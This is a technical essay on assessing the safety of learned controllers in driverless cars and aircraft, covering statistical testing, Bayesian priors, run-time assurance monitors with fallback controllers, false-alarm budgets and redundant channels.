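Developers usually correct each failure and continue testing, so the finished system should be more reliable than its average record during testing. Analysts use reliability-growth models to estimate this improvement by fitting a curve to the times between successive failures and extending it to the latest version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six corrections. They fitted a curve in which each correction reduced the failure probability by the same factor, and generously assumed that it would hold down to 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. To reach that rate, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from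 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Real debugging slows down in the same way. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running. It had risen to 1,054 seconds after 130 failures and 74,364 seconds. The system had run nearly twelve times as long but was less than four times as reliable. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it removes less risk. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years.

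Even a well-fitted growth curve cannot show whether the latest correction introduced a new fault, or limit how bad that fault could be. Littlewood regards this as the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, more serious than the slow progress. The cautious approach is to treat the corrected program as new and count only the failure-free hours since the correction. A programmer can often say which functions a one-line correction affects, but retraining a neural network can change every weight, including those that produced good behaviour elsewhere. The cautious approach therefore seems even more appropriate for neural networks.

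Growth models can still help to plan tests. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted several to 51 months of data on Waymo's disengagements, when control passed from the car to its test driver. They could improve predictions of future disengagements by checking each model's past forecasts and correcting for its errors. They warn against treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, since a driver who comes to trust the car may take over less often when a takeover is needed.

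Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, has a further objection to the cycle of driving, failing and fixing. In slides for a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018), he imagines two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Both drive a billion miles, and the developers fix every problem they see.

Suppose two cars each meet a surprise once every million miles on average, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The test reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. It also meets about a thousand surprises during the test, but nearly all are of different kinds, so the test reveals only about 1 per cent of the kinds. After the developers fix all of these, the car still meets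 a surprise once every 1.01 million miles.

The total rate after testing is the sum over all kinds of surprise of

λᵢ × e^(−λᵢ*T*),

where λᵢ is the rate of one kind and the exponential is the chance that the test missed it. For the first car the exponential is e⁻¹⁰, so almost none of the risk remains. For the second it is e^(−0.01), so almost all of it does. Before the test the two cars have the same failure rate, and nobody could tell them apart by counting failures. The developers could tell during the test, because the first car's failures would keep repeating and the second car's would not.

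Statisticians call the second case a heavy tail. How heavy the tail is for driving has to be measured, and Koopman put a question mark after the phrase on his slide. The IBM figures show that ordinary software can have a heavy tail, and open roads probably offer more variety than a computer's workload. But a single fix may cover many kinds of surprise. For example, a network retrained on overturned lorries may also get better at overturned vans. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations. How well this works depends on how well the network generalises, which the developers would have to test.

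His example optimistically assumes that every fix works. In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov (2026) complains that the same types of robotaxi accident keep happening. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year, and passengers have repeatedly opened doors into traffic. Repeated failures like these are easy to find, so there is still plenty of risk to remove before a heavy tail becomes the main obstacle.

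### Starting with some confidence

The failure-free bound leaves out what a developer knows about a car before it goes on the road. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge by describing beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updating it with the test results. But a full distribution contains far more detail than anyone can justify, and when the tests produce few failures or none, the unjustified details can determine the result.

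Zhao, Strigini and colleagues address this with conservative Bayesian inference. They ask the assessor for only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some very low value. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test.

For the motorway example, suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times better than the target. If the car then drives without a fatal crash, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It puts the 90 per cent at exactly 10⁻⁸, the value in the permitted range that a clean record supports least. It puts the other 10 per cent just above 10⁻⁷, where the car misses the target but is otherwise as likely as possible to get through the test. After *T* failure-free hours, the odds that the car is the good one are

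(0.9/0.1) × e^(−10⁻⁸*T*) / e^(−10⁻⁷*T*) = 9 × e^(9 × 10⁻⁸*T*).

A confidence of 95 per cent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The car therefore needs ln(19/9)/(9 × 10⁻⁸), or about 8.3 million hours of testing. A thousand cars could complete this in just over 11 months, compared with 3.4 years under the classical calculation.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁷ |
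|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for the American death rate. If assessors were 90 per cent confident before testing that a car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, they would need 69 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. At 10 per cent confidence, they would need 476 million miles, well above the 275 million in the RAND study.

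The last row of the table shows how much the prior contributes. An engineer who starts out 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸ needs no test driving. One who starts at 90 per cent needs 8.3 million hours, which only about doubles the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1, so most of the final confidence comes from the prior. The prior also has to concern a rate well below the target. If the engineer were 90 per cent confident only that the car met the 10⁻⁷ target itself, the worst prior would place one rate just below the target and the other just above it, and no amount of failure-free driving would distinguish them.

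A fatal crash also raises the testing requirement more here than in the classical calculation. If one occurs and nobody can rule out that the car's true rate is as low as 10⁻¹⁰, the worst prior puts the 90 per cent at 10⁻¹⁰, because a crash is so unlikely at that rate that it counts heavily against the car having it. The requirement rises from 8.3 million hours to about 77 million, compared with 47 million in the classical calculation.

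The argument therefore depends on what could justify the 90 per cent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that relatively high prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible, but does not say where that confidence would come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simulation, experience with similar projects, or verification of a simple safety system that can stop the car without machine learning.

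None of these easily supports a rate of 10⁻⁸. Simulated driving would have to cover about 300 million failure-free hours for 95 per cent confidence in such a rate, and somebody would have to show that failures were as frequent in the simulator as on real roads. For similar projects, the 90 per cent means roughly that nine out of ten cars with the same evidence would meet 10⁻⁸, but no company has ten such cars with hundreds of millions of hours of driving each. The simple safety system is the most promising basis because engineers can verify its logic by conventional means, but correct logic will not stop the car if glare hides the obstacle from its sensors too. Expert judgement has to fill the gaps, but Littlewood cites a study in which even physicists were overconfident in their judgements.

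Conservative Bayesian inference is still useful because engineers who use it must state this belief as a number that others can challenge. The method takes that number as given and makes conservative assumptions about everything else.

### Which test hours count

All these calculations assume that the test hours resemble the service hours. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical, not merely similar. In their example, a rare combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, which stops it from doing its normal job. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, a perfect record in the old application doesn't show that the software will be reliable in the new one.

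A small difference between test and service conditions can greatly reduce the evidence a test provides. Suppose the motorway car fails only in low sun on a wet road. These conditions make up 1 per cent of its hours in service but only 0.2 per cent of its test hours, because the company tested mostly in a dry region. The failure rate in the test is therefore a fifth of the rate in service, and 30 million test hours provide only as much evidence as 6 million hours in service conditions. The engineers could correct for this if they knew which conditions caused the failures.

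Developers do not always know what their software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. A long operating record would have revealed the problem only if GPS had been lost during that period.

The exponential formula also assumes that each hour is an independent trial. If a thousand cars drive the same motorway on the same sunny afternoon, the result is closer to one trial repeated a thousand times. Software that can handle that motorway in that weather will probably get all the cars through, so their combined hours exaggerate how varied the test was. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that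 successive miles are independent. It shows that observing some failures can allow confidence in a reliability bound to grow towards certainty. This is because an unbroken run of successes may only mean that the tests were all alike, and occasional failures are a sign that they varied.

Independence is even harder to justify when a controller has memory. If it tracks other vehicles from one image to the next, its response to each image depends on earlier ones. Ladkin and Littlewood allow software with memory if it returns to a known starting state and engineers count everything between two resets as one input. For a car, that could mean treating a whole journey as a single trial.

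The testers must also notice every failure. This is difficult because most test cars have carried a driver who takes over before a fatal crash can happen. The company then has to work out what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over, and if its reconstruction is too optimistic, it won't count a dangerous failure.

The hardest condition for a manufacturer to meet is keeping the software unchanged. A 3.4-year test requires 3.4 years without an update, which no company developing driverless cars is likely to accept. Zhao and colleagues partly defend pooling data across versions. If a simple, unchanging safety system prevents most of the accidents, the overall rate may stay roughly constant while the neural networks change. They call this a first approximation, because a new network will make different errors, and the safety system may be worse at catching those.

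### Where the calculation is practical

These objections are strongest for very low rates. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that rough figures are valuable at more modest targets. His example is a small fault tree in which an accident happens if a program and a mechanical part both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The mechanical part fails with probability 10⁻² and the third part with 10⁻⁵. If the engineers assume that software never fails, the third part looks like the largest risk and they will work on that. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the program, the program and mechanical part both fail with probability 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the risk from the third part. An estimate within a factor of ten is enough to direct their effort to the larger risk.

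By the same arithmetic, 4.6 million successful tests support a failure probability of at most one in a million per demand, with 99 per cent confidence. Ashmore's automated rig ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, fast enough to make that many tests easy for small embedded programs. He concedes that software that runs continuously is different, because 4.6 million hours of testing is barely plausible. An automated rig also needs a way to decide whether each answer is correct, which for camera images requires reliable labels.

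The nuclear industry has tested a safety function to a modest target. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British power station, acts only when the reactor needs shutting down, so its target is a probability of failure per demand. Claiming 10⁻⁴ with 99 per cent confidence takes 46,000 failure-free demands, and Littlewood reports that engineers carried out such a test. The experts who assessed the software had accepted only 10⁻³, partly because the tests available to them did not represent real demands. That was enough because a simpler hard-wired system backed up the software. Ladkin and Littlewood think this kind of evaluation should be routine for software that performs safety functions, but they know of very few adequate examples.

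The motorway car's obstacle braking can also be tested per demand. If a runtime monitor catches 99 per cent of the learned controller's errors, the controller can be allowed to miss one obstacle in 2,500. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than that would take three times 2,500, or 7,500, encounters without a miss. That would mean 750,000 hours of ordinary driving, with one obstacle every 100 hours, or 750 hours on a test track that staged ten encounters an hour. The track result would apply to real motorways only if the staged obstacles had the same variety as the real ones.

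The engineers would still have to show that the monitor catches 99 per cent of the errors, which takes about 300 controller failures, all of them caught. If the controller fails once in 2,500 encounters, they would have to stage 750,000 encounters to collect 300 failures, the same number they would need to test the controller and monitor together as a single system. They can avoid this only by making the controller fail on purpose, and then they need evidence that the monitor catches natural failures as reliably as provoked ones.

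## Monitor the controller in operation and switch to a simpler one

Engineers can avoid relying on the learned controller alone by adding a runtime monitor and a fallback controller. The monitor checks the learned controller many times a second, and the fallback takes over if the monitor rejects what the learned controller is doing. The fallback only has to keep the vehicle safe, not drive it well, so it may be simple enough to verify by conventional means.

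### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement, which they called Simplex, so that factories and defence systems could change their control software without shutting down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused an improved process because the last change to the code had stopped production. The usual protection was to run one program on several computers and follow the majority. However, identical copies repeat the same design error, and voting obstructs upgrades because the old version outvotes a new one running on a minority of the computers, while a bug in a new version running on a majority makes the whole system fail.

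In Simplex, the two controllers may behave differently as long as both keep the system safe. Sha and his co-authors compare this to an airliner's oxygen masks, which are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive. They divide a system's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs) and the hazardous states in between. The monitor has to switch controllers while the system is in a hazardous state and the fallback controller can still prevent a mishap.

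The untrusted new software can be a neural network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that verifying the monitor gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when that controller changes. This would remove one of the main obstacles to arguing safety from test driving, where each retrained network restarts the count of failure-free hours. But they think engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. They also advise using a simple controller without a monitor if it can meet the requirements, because a monitor adds cost and more parts that can fail.

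The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the monitor and the fallback controller must both run in every control cycle. If they run on the same computer as the neural network and that computer's operating system crashes, the vehicle loses all three.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call the same approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM sets out the parts of such a system and their functions, mainly for drones, in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021).

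| Part | ASTM's name | In the motorway example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Complex function | Network that steers and brakes |
| Check on incoming data | Input manager | Rejects impossible or contradictory sensor readings |
| Runtime monitor | Safety monitor | Compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance |
| Switch | RTA switch | Passes one controller's commands to the brakes and steering |
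| Fallback controller | Recovery function | Brakes to a halt in the lane |

Every part except the learned controller must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment requires. If an error by the network could be catastrophic, the monitor and the fallback controller must therefore meet a standard of rigour that the network cannot. ASTM hopes that manufacturers will then be able to upgrade the network after certification with few changes to the approval, but it warns them against using a monitor to make up for a poor network.

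The standard defines two limits. The outer one is the edge of safe operation, and if the vehicle crosses it, the whole arrangement has failed. Crossing the inner one triggers the switch. The gap between them must leave time to notice the problem, choose a fallback manoeuvre, start it, switch over and recover.

The arrangement works only where the monitor can detect the problem and the fallback controller can deal with it. In the motorway example, a radar may detect a stopped lorry on an icy road, but the fallback controller cannot brake hard enough. ASTM requires designers to identify the conditions that both can handle and keep the vehicle within them. The monitor and the fallback controller therefore limit the operating domain, however capable the network is.

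### Where the monitor has to switch

The monitor must switch while the vehicle is still in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls this a recoverable state. A car driving at 160 km/h towards a wall 60 centimetres away is no longer in one, because it has not crashed yet but can't avoid crashing.

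For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the boundary comes from the stopping distance. If the car travels at speed *v*, the fallback controller brakes at deceleration *a*, and the brakes take a time τ to respond, the state is recoverable as long as the distance to the obstacle is at least

*v*τ + *v*²/2*a*.

At 100 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 14 + 64 = 78 metres. The monitor has to switch slightly earlier because, after approving a command, it cannot intervene until its next check. If it checks every tenth of a second and the network could accelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s² between checks, the switching distance increases to 83 metres.

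The result depends heavily on how hard the car can brake. At 4 m/s², on a wet road, the boundary is at 115 metres. The operating domain guarantees a view of only 150 metres, so the learned controller would have just over a second to respond to a newly visible obstacle before the monitor switched to the fallback controller. At 3 m/s², the boundary is at 148 metres, and the fallback controller would brake almost as soon as an obstacle came into view.

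Engineers can calculate the boundary in advance for a car braking in a straight line, but an aircraft can roll, climb and turn, so its set of recoverable states is often too complicated to write down. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the current state in every cycle and check that it avoids all hazards. The manoeuvre must end in a condition that the fallback controller can maintain, such as standing still for a car or flying in a circle for an aeroplane. Hobbs and her co-authors caution that the prediction is less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

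Such a check can make up for an unverified fallback controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that accepts a new command only if it has a safe plan for what to do afterwards, and otherwise carries out the last plan that passed. The paper proves that this prevented collisions between F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The proof covers a real F-16 only as far as the aircraft behaves like the paper's model of it.

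The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the learned controller. If it hands control back as soon as the vehicle is inside the boundary, the learned controller may push the vehicle out again, and the two controllers can alternate many times a second. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the learned controller gets control back only when the vehicle is both safe and stable.

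### Monitors that check physical limits

The best-known monitor in aviation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises a human pilot. It has been in service on American F-16s since 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in one fallback manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path, plus a margin, touches the ground, the system takes control. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9g, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

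The designers also had to decide how long the system could wait before acting. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the pilots' ratings to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre could still succeed. An alert pilot would have acted by then, so a system that waits that long does not get in the way. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that preventing collisions ranked third among the requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, so it would not protect a learned controller in those phases of flight.

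Trains have a similar safeguard. The European Train Control System calculates a braking curve back from the point where the train must stop. At a deceleration *a*, the highest safe speed at distance *d* from that point is √(2*ad*). A train that can brake at 1 m/s² may travel at 161 km/h one kilometre away and at 51 km/h 100 metres away, less a margin for delays. The system warns a driver who is going too fast, then applies the brakes. It could supervise a learned controller in the same way, and errors in the network's camera perception would not affect it because it relies on the signalling, track-mounted beacons and speed sensors. But the signalling does not detect fallen trees, so the system would not brake for one that the network missed.

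Cars need a limit that allows for other drivers. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules in 2017 called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It requires a following distance of at least

*v*ρ + ½*A*ρ² + (*v* + *A*ρ)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*.

Here *v* is the car's speed and *u* that of the car in front. The formula assumes that the following car accelerates at up to *A* during its response time ρ and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than *B*. If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, ρ is half a second, and *A*, *b* and *B* are 2, 6 and 8 m/s², the required gap is 35 metres. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry, however, it decelerates at much more than 8 m/s², and the following car would need up to 83 metres. RSS is meant to keep an automated car from causing a collision under reasonable assumptions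 about other road users, not to prevent every collision.

A monitor can also adjust the learned controller's commands instead of replacing them. One method uses a control barrier function *h*, a quantity that is positive as long as the vehicle is safe. For a car approaching an obstacle, *h* can be the distance left over after an emergency stop, *d* − *v*²/2*a*. The rule is that *h* may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

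d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

For the car, this limits acceleration to *a*(α*h*/*v* − 1). If *a* = 6 m/s², α = 1 per second and delays are ignored, a car travelling at 100 km/h may no longer accelerate at 92 metres from the obstacle. At the same speed, it has to brake at 3 m/s² or harder at 78 metres, and at the full 6 m/s² at 64 metres. The filter passes on any command that satisfies the limit and otherwise chooses the closest one that does.

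According to Hobbs and her co-authors, a safety filter produces smoother control than a switch and avoids rapid alternation between controllers, but requires more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), however, lists chattering among the drawbacks of safety filters. It describes Simplex as a suitable alternative for vehicles with little computing power, although safe switching rules are hard to derive. A filter's smoothness probably depends on its implementation.

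### A taxiing experiment

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network used camera images to estimate how far an aircraft was from the centre line of a runway or taxiway. The estimate guided the steering. To make the network fail on demand, Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon.

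Three conventional methods estimated the same distance, one from satellite navigation, one from the painted line in the camera image, and one from inertial sensors. The system used whichever estimate had the smallest expected error, predicted where the aircraft would stop if it braked, and ordered it to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data and helped determine when normal taxiing could resume.

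The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report how many runs there were, how many errors the monitors missed or how many stops were unnecessary, so the experiment shows that the design can cope with a badly trained network but not how reliably. A network trained on data from the wrong half of the day also makes large and persistent errors, which are easier to catch than a rare error by a good network.

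Other projects have moved to real aircraft. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing, working with EASA, has tested taxiing controlled by machine learning on a Cessna Caravan. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a flight-test plan in which a neural network flies as a wingman, with run-time assurance to prevent collisions. The plan also includes a safety pilot who can take over at any moment, and it permits only daylight flights in scenarios prepared in advance.

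### Monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether the network's input resembles the data it was trained on. Engineers call unfamiliar inputs "out of distribution". This approach is attractive because the monitor can detect when the network's answer may be unreliable without having to compute the right answer itself.

SafeML, one such method, measures the statistical distance between new data and the training data. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, tested it in a simulated platoon, a line of automated cars following one with a human driver. A network trained on German road signs sorted each sign into one of 43 classes, and the class set the car's speed limit. For each of the image's three colour channels, the monitor calculated a p-value, the probability that training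 data would lie at least as far away as the new image did. It marked the image as unreliable if any p-value fell below 0.01. A probabilistic model then combined this result with the car's speed, its distance from the next car and its sensor quality to select one of six safety states. In the most serious state, the car ignored the network and switched to simple adaptive cruise control.

At this threshold, each of the three channels rejects 1 per cent of ordinary images if the test is accurate. Under the formula given by Arshadizadeh and colleagues, one channel is enough to reject an image, so together the channels reject between 1 and 3 per cent. A car that passed 100 signs an hour would have one to three false alarms an hour. That rate may be tolerable if the car only changes to a simpler cruise control, but not if it makes an emergency stop. Elsewhere in the same paper, all three channels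 must reject an image, which would produce fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar images. The simulation was not designed to assess performance in real time.

A controller can produce wrong outputs even when its inputs are familiar. In the runway study by Paul and colleagues, the network trained on all conditions still had its largest errors at night. Night images were in its training data, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to reject them.

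Conformal prediction attaches an error margin to each output instead. Engineers run the network on, for example, 1,000 fresh examples with known answers and sort the errors by size. If they use the 991st smallest error as the margin, the next error has at least a 99 per cent chance of falling within it. If the margin is 4 metres, the monitor subtracts 4 metres from the estimated distance before comparing it with the stopping distance. A probability of 99.99 per cent requires at least 9,999 examples, which is feasible. But the guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, so it may not hold when conditions change. The probability is also an average over all situations, so the margin may still be too small every time the sun is low.

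A vehicle could become more cautious when its images are poor, instead of rejecting them. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), from a group of universities that does research for the FAA, proposes a measure of image quality that could help set wider safety margins for drones in poor visibility. A car could similarly slow down in fog. Slowing from 100 km/h to 60 km/h would shorten its braking distance from 64 metres to 23.

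### How often the monitor may miss

Suppose the learned controller in the motorway example issues one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, and every command that the monitor misses causes a fatal crash. If *q* is the probability of a miss, the target requires

10⁻³ × *q* ≤ 10⁻⁷,

so the monitor may miss one dangerous command in 10,000. This gives the whole target to such commands, and any allowance for other hazards would make the requirement stricter. Auto GCAS has a stated reliability of 98 per cent. If this means that it fails on one occasion in 50, the motorway monitor has to be 200 times better.

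To show this by counting, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would have to observe the monitor catch 30,000 dangerous commands without a miss. If the learned controller issues one every 1,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours, the same as testing the whole car. Improving the controller does not shorten the test. If it issued a dangerous command only once every 10,000 hours, the monitor could be allowed to miss one in 1,000, but observing the 3,000 commands needed to show this would still take 30 million hours.

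The monitor therefore saves testing only if engineers can obtain separate evidence about it. The rule that compares the measured distance with the stopping distance takes a few lines of code. Engineers can prove that it triggers braking in time at every possible speed and distance, provided that the measurement is right and the brakes work as assumed. Carmakers already know how to test brakes, so engineers still need evidence about the sensor that measures the distance.

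Engineers can test this sensor on any obstacle, whether or not the network has made a mistake. If they allot the sensor nearly all of the permitted one miss in 10,000, it must detect 30,000 obstacles without a miss. This takes 3,000 hours on a track that stages ten obstacles an hour, and the obstacles must be as varied as those on real motorways. Showing that the learned controller issues no more than one dangerous command per 1,000 hours takes another 3,000 hours of driving without a dangerous command. Together, the tests support the target with at least 90 per cent confidence after 6,000 hours instead of 30 million.

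This saving is lost if the sensor and the network tend to miss the same obstacles. The monitor also has to check for the kinds of dangerous commands that the network gives. A stopping-distance rule, for example, does not prevent a car from steering into the next lane.

### What false alarms cost

A monitor that intervenes unnecessarily can also kill someone. Suppose the motorway monitor raises one false alarm per 100 hours, and the resulting stop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a fatal crash, for example because a lorry hits the car from behind. The rate of fatal crashes from false alarms is

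10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

This uses up the entire target, even if the monitor catches every dangerous command. To keep the risk from false alarms to a tenth of the target, the monitor may raise only one false alarm per 1,000 hours, unless engineers make the stop safer.

A monitor that checks ten images a second makes 3.6 million checks in 100 hours. To average one false alarm in that time, it could wrongly reject only one image in 3.6 million, assuming the checks were independent. A threshold that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of images would produce 360 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require several suspicious images in a row before the monitor acts, but waiting for five takes half a second, in which the car travels 14 metres. Successive images also tend to share misleading features, such as a shadow, so this requirement removes fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were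 independent.

Braking more gently, at 3 m/s², gives the lorry behind more time, but the monitor then has to switch at 148 metres instead of 83. At that distance a sensor is less reliable at detecting whether an object is in the car's own lane, so the number of false alarms will probably rise. Steering onto the hard shoulder avoids leaving the car in a live lane, but the fallback controller then has to check that there is a shoulder and that it is empty, and each such addition makes the controller harder to verify.

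ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate but does not give a number. The right rate depends on the fallback manoeuvre. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by only a few seconds, so its designers can make the sensor very sensitive. The monitor in a car on a motorway has to be much less sensitive, because an unnecessary fallback manoeuvre there has more serious consequences.

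### When the monitor relies on the same perception

Several of these monitors compare a measured distance with a limit, so they can fail if the measurement is wrong. If the Tesla that drove under a trailer in 2016 had carried a stopping-distance monitor that used the same perception as Autopilot, the monitor would have classed the road as clear and the car's speed as safe.

ASTM addresses this by restricting the monitor and the fallback controller to trustworthy data. The input manager rejects values outside the possible range and compares separate measurements. But if a network misses a lorry, it reports an empty lane, which is a possible value and matches its report from a moment earlier, so only another measurement of the lane can reveal the error.

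A radar with conventional software could provide it, but bridges, signs and crash barriers also reflect radar. To avoid constant false alarms, many driver-assistance systems have given little weight to radar echoes from stationary objects, but the motorway monitor has to detect those objects. Lidar can measure an object's shape more precisely, although heavy rain or spray can impair both it and the camera.

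Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a fallback controller that are easier to verify than the network. The answer depends on the task. On a runway, the centre line is in a known place and satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position. Auto GCAS uses a map of the terrain, and train protection uses the signalling. A motorway monitor has no map of new hazards, such as a lorry that overturned five minutes ago. It can still check for something large and solid in the lane without recognising what it is, which is simpler than driving. To judge whether a person on the verge is about to step into the road, the monitor would probably need a neural network of its own, which would raise the same verification problem.

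### When there is no safe state nearby

An aeroplane in flight cannot stop as a car can. It can circle while it has fuel and clear airspace, but it must eventually land, and the fallback controller must then locate the runway.

Magnetic levitation leaves hardly any time to switch controllers. If a magnet lost all its force, the train would fall the one-centimetre gap in about 45 milliseconds, and a monitor that checked ten times a second could miss it. Even with a much faster monitor, the fallback controller would have the same task as the learned one. It has to keep the train levitated during braking, because it cannot switch off the magnets at 400 km/h.

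ASTM distinguishes fallback functions that are "fail safe" from those that are "fail functional", which keep the vehicle operating. The longer a vehicle needs to reach a safe state, the more of the original task the fallback controller has to perform. On a fast train or an aircraft, the fallback becomes a second complete controller, which needs its own sensors, computer and power supply to keep working when the first one fails.

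## Add redundant channels and allow for shared failures

A vehicle that has to carry a second complete controller can run both all the time, as separate channels. Either channel should be able to keep the vehicle safe if the other fails. The benefit depends on how often both fail together.

### Copying the hardware and copying the network

Suppose a computer breaks down once in 100,000 hours. If two such computers break down independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli accept that it is reasonable to assume physical faults are independent if the computers have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding from their surroundings.

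Even so, a single cause can make supposedly separate channels fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Copies of a network share the same errors. If engineers give each copy its own camera and mount the cameras a metre apart, a borderline error may affect only one copy. But a lorry lying on its side, unlike anything in the training data, is just as unfamiliar from either camera, so both copies may misread it.

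### Making the channels different

The simplest way to get a different network is to retrain it on the same images from new random starting weights. This changes some borderline decisions but leaves the same gaps in the training data. New images can fill some of those gaps, and another type of network may make different errors. A separate team may make different choices throughout, although two teams can easily use the same public images or the same labelling rules. If those rules leave out debris on the road, both networks will learn to ignore it.

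Giving each channel different sensors removes more of the common causes of failure. Radar, for example, works in the dark and in glare. A conventional second channel uses no training data, but it can still share a mistake in the requirements. If nobody considered a cable hanging from a bridge when writing the requirements, both channels may fail to handle one.

Engineers must also decide what happens when the channels disagree. With two channels, a comparison shows that one is wrong but not which one. Knight and Leveson describe two systems where this was enough. The Airbus A310 had two different programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart, because the crew could land without it. Railway signalling around Gothenburg also ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. A vehicle without such a safe response needs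 at least three channels, so that it can follow the majority, or one channel that can check the other, as a runtime monitor does.

If a car brakes whenever either of two obstacle-detection channels reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it, but it brakes for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, it has fewer false alarms but more misses. A two-out-of-three vote can reduce both compared with a single channel. When each channel errs independently with a small probability *p*, the majority errs with a probability of about 3*p*².

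### What shared failures cost

Suppose the motorway car has two channels that each fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and it has a fatal crash if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the rate of fatal crashes is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour,

a tenth of the target. If 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that also makes the other channel fail, the shared failures alone occur at a rate of

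0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is ten times the target.

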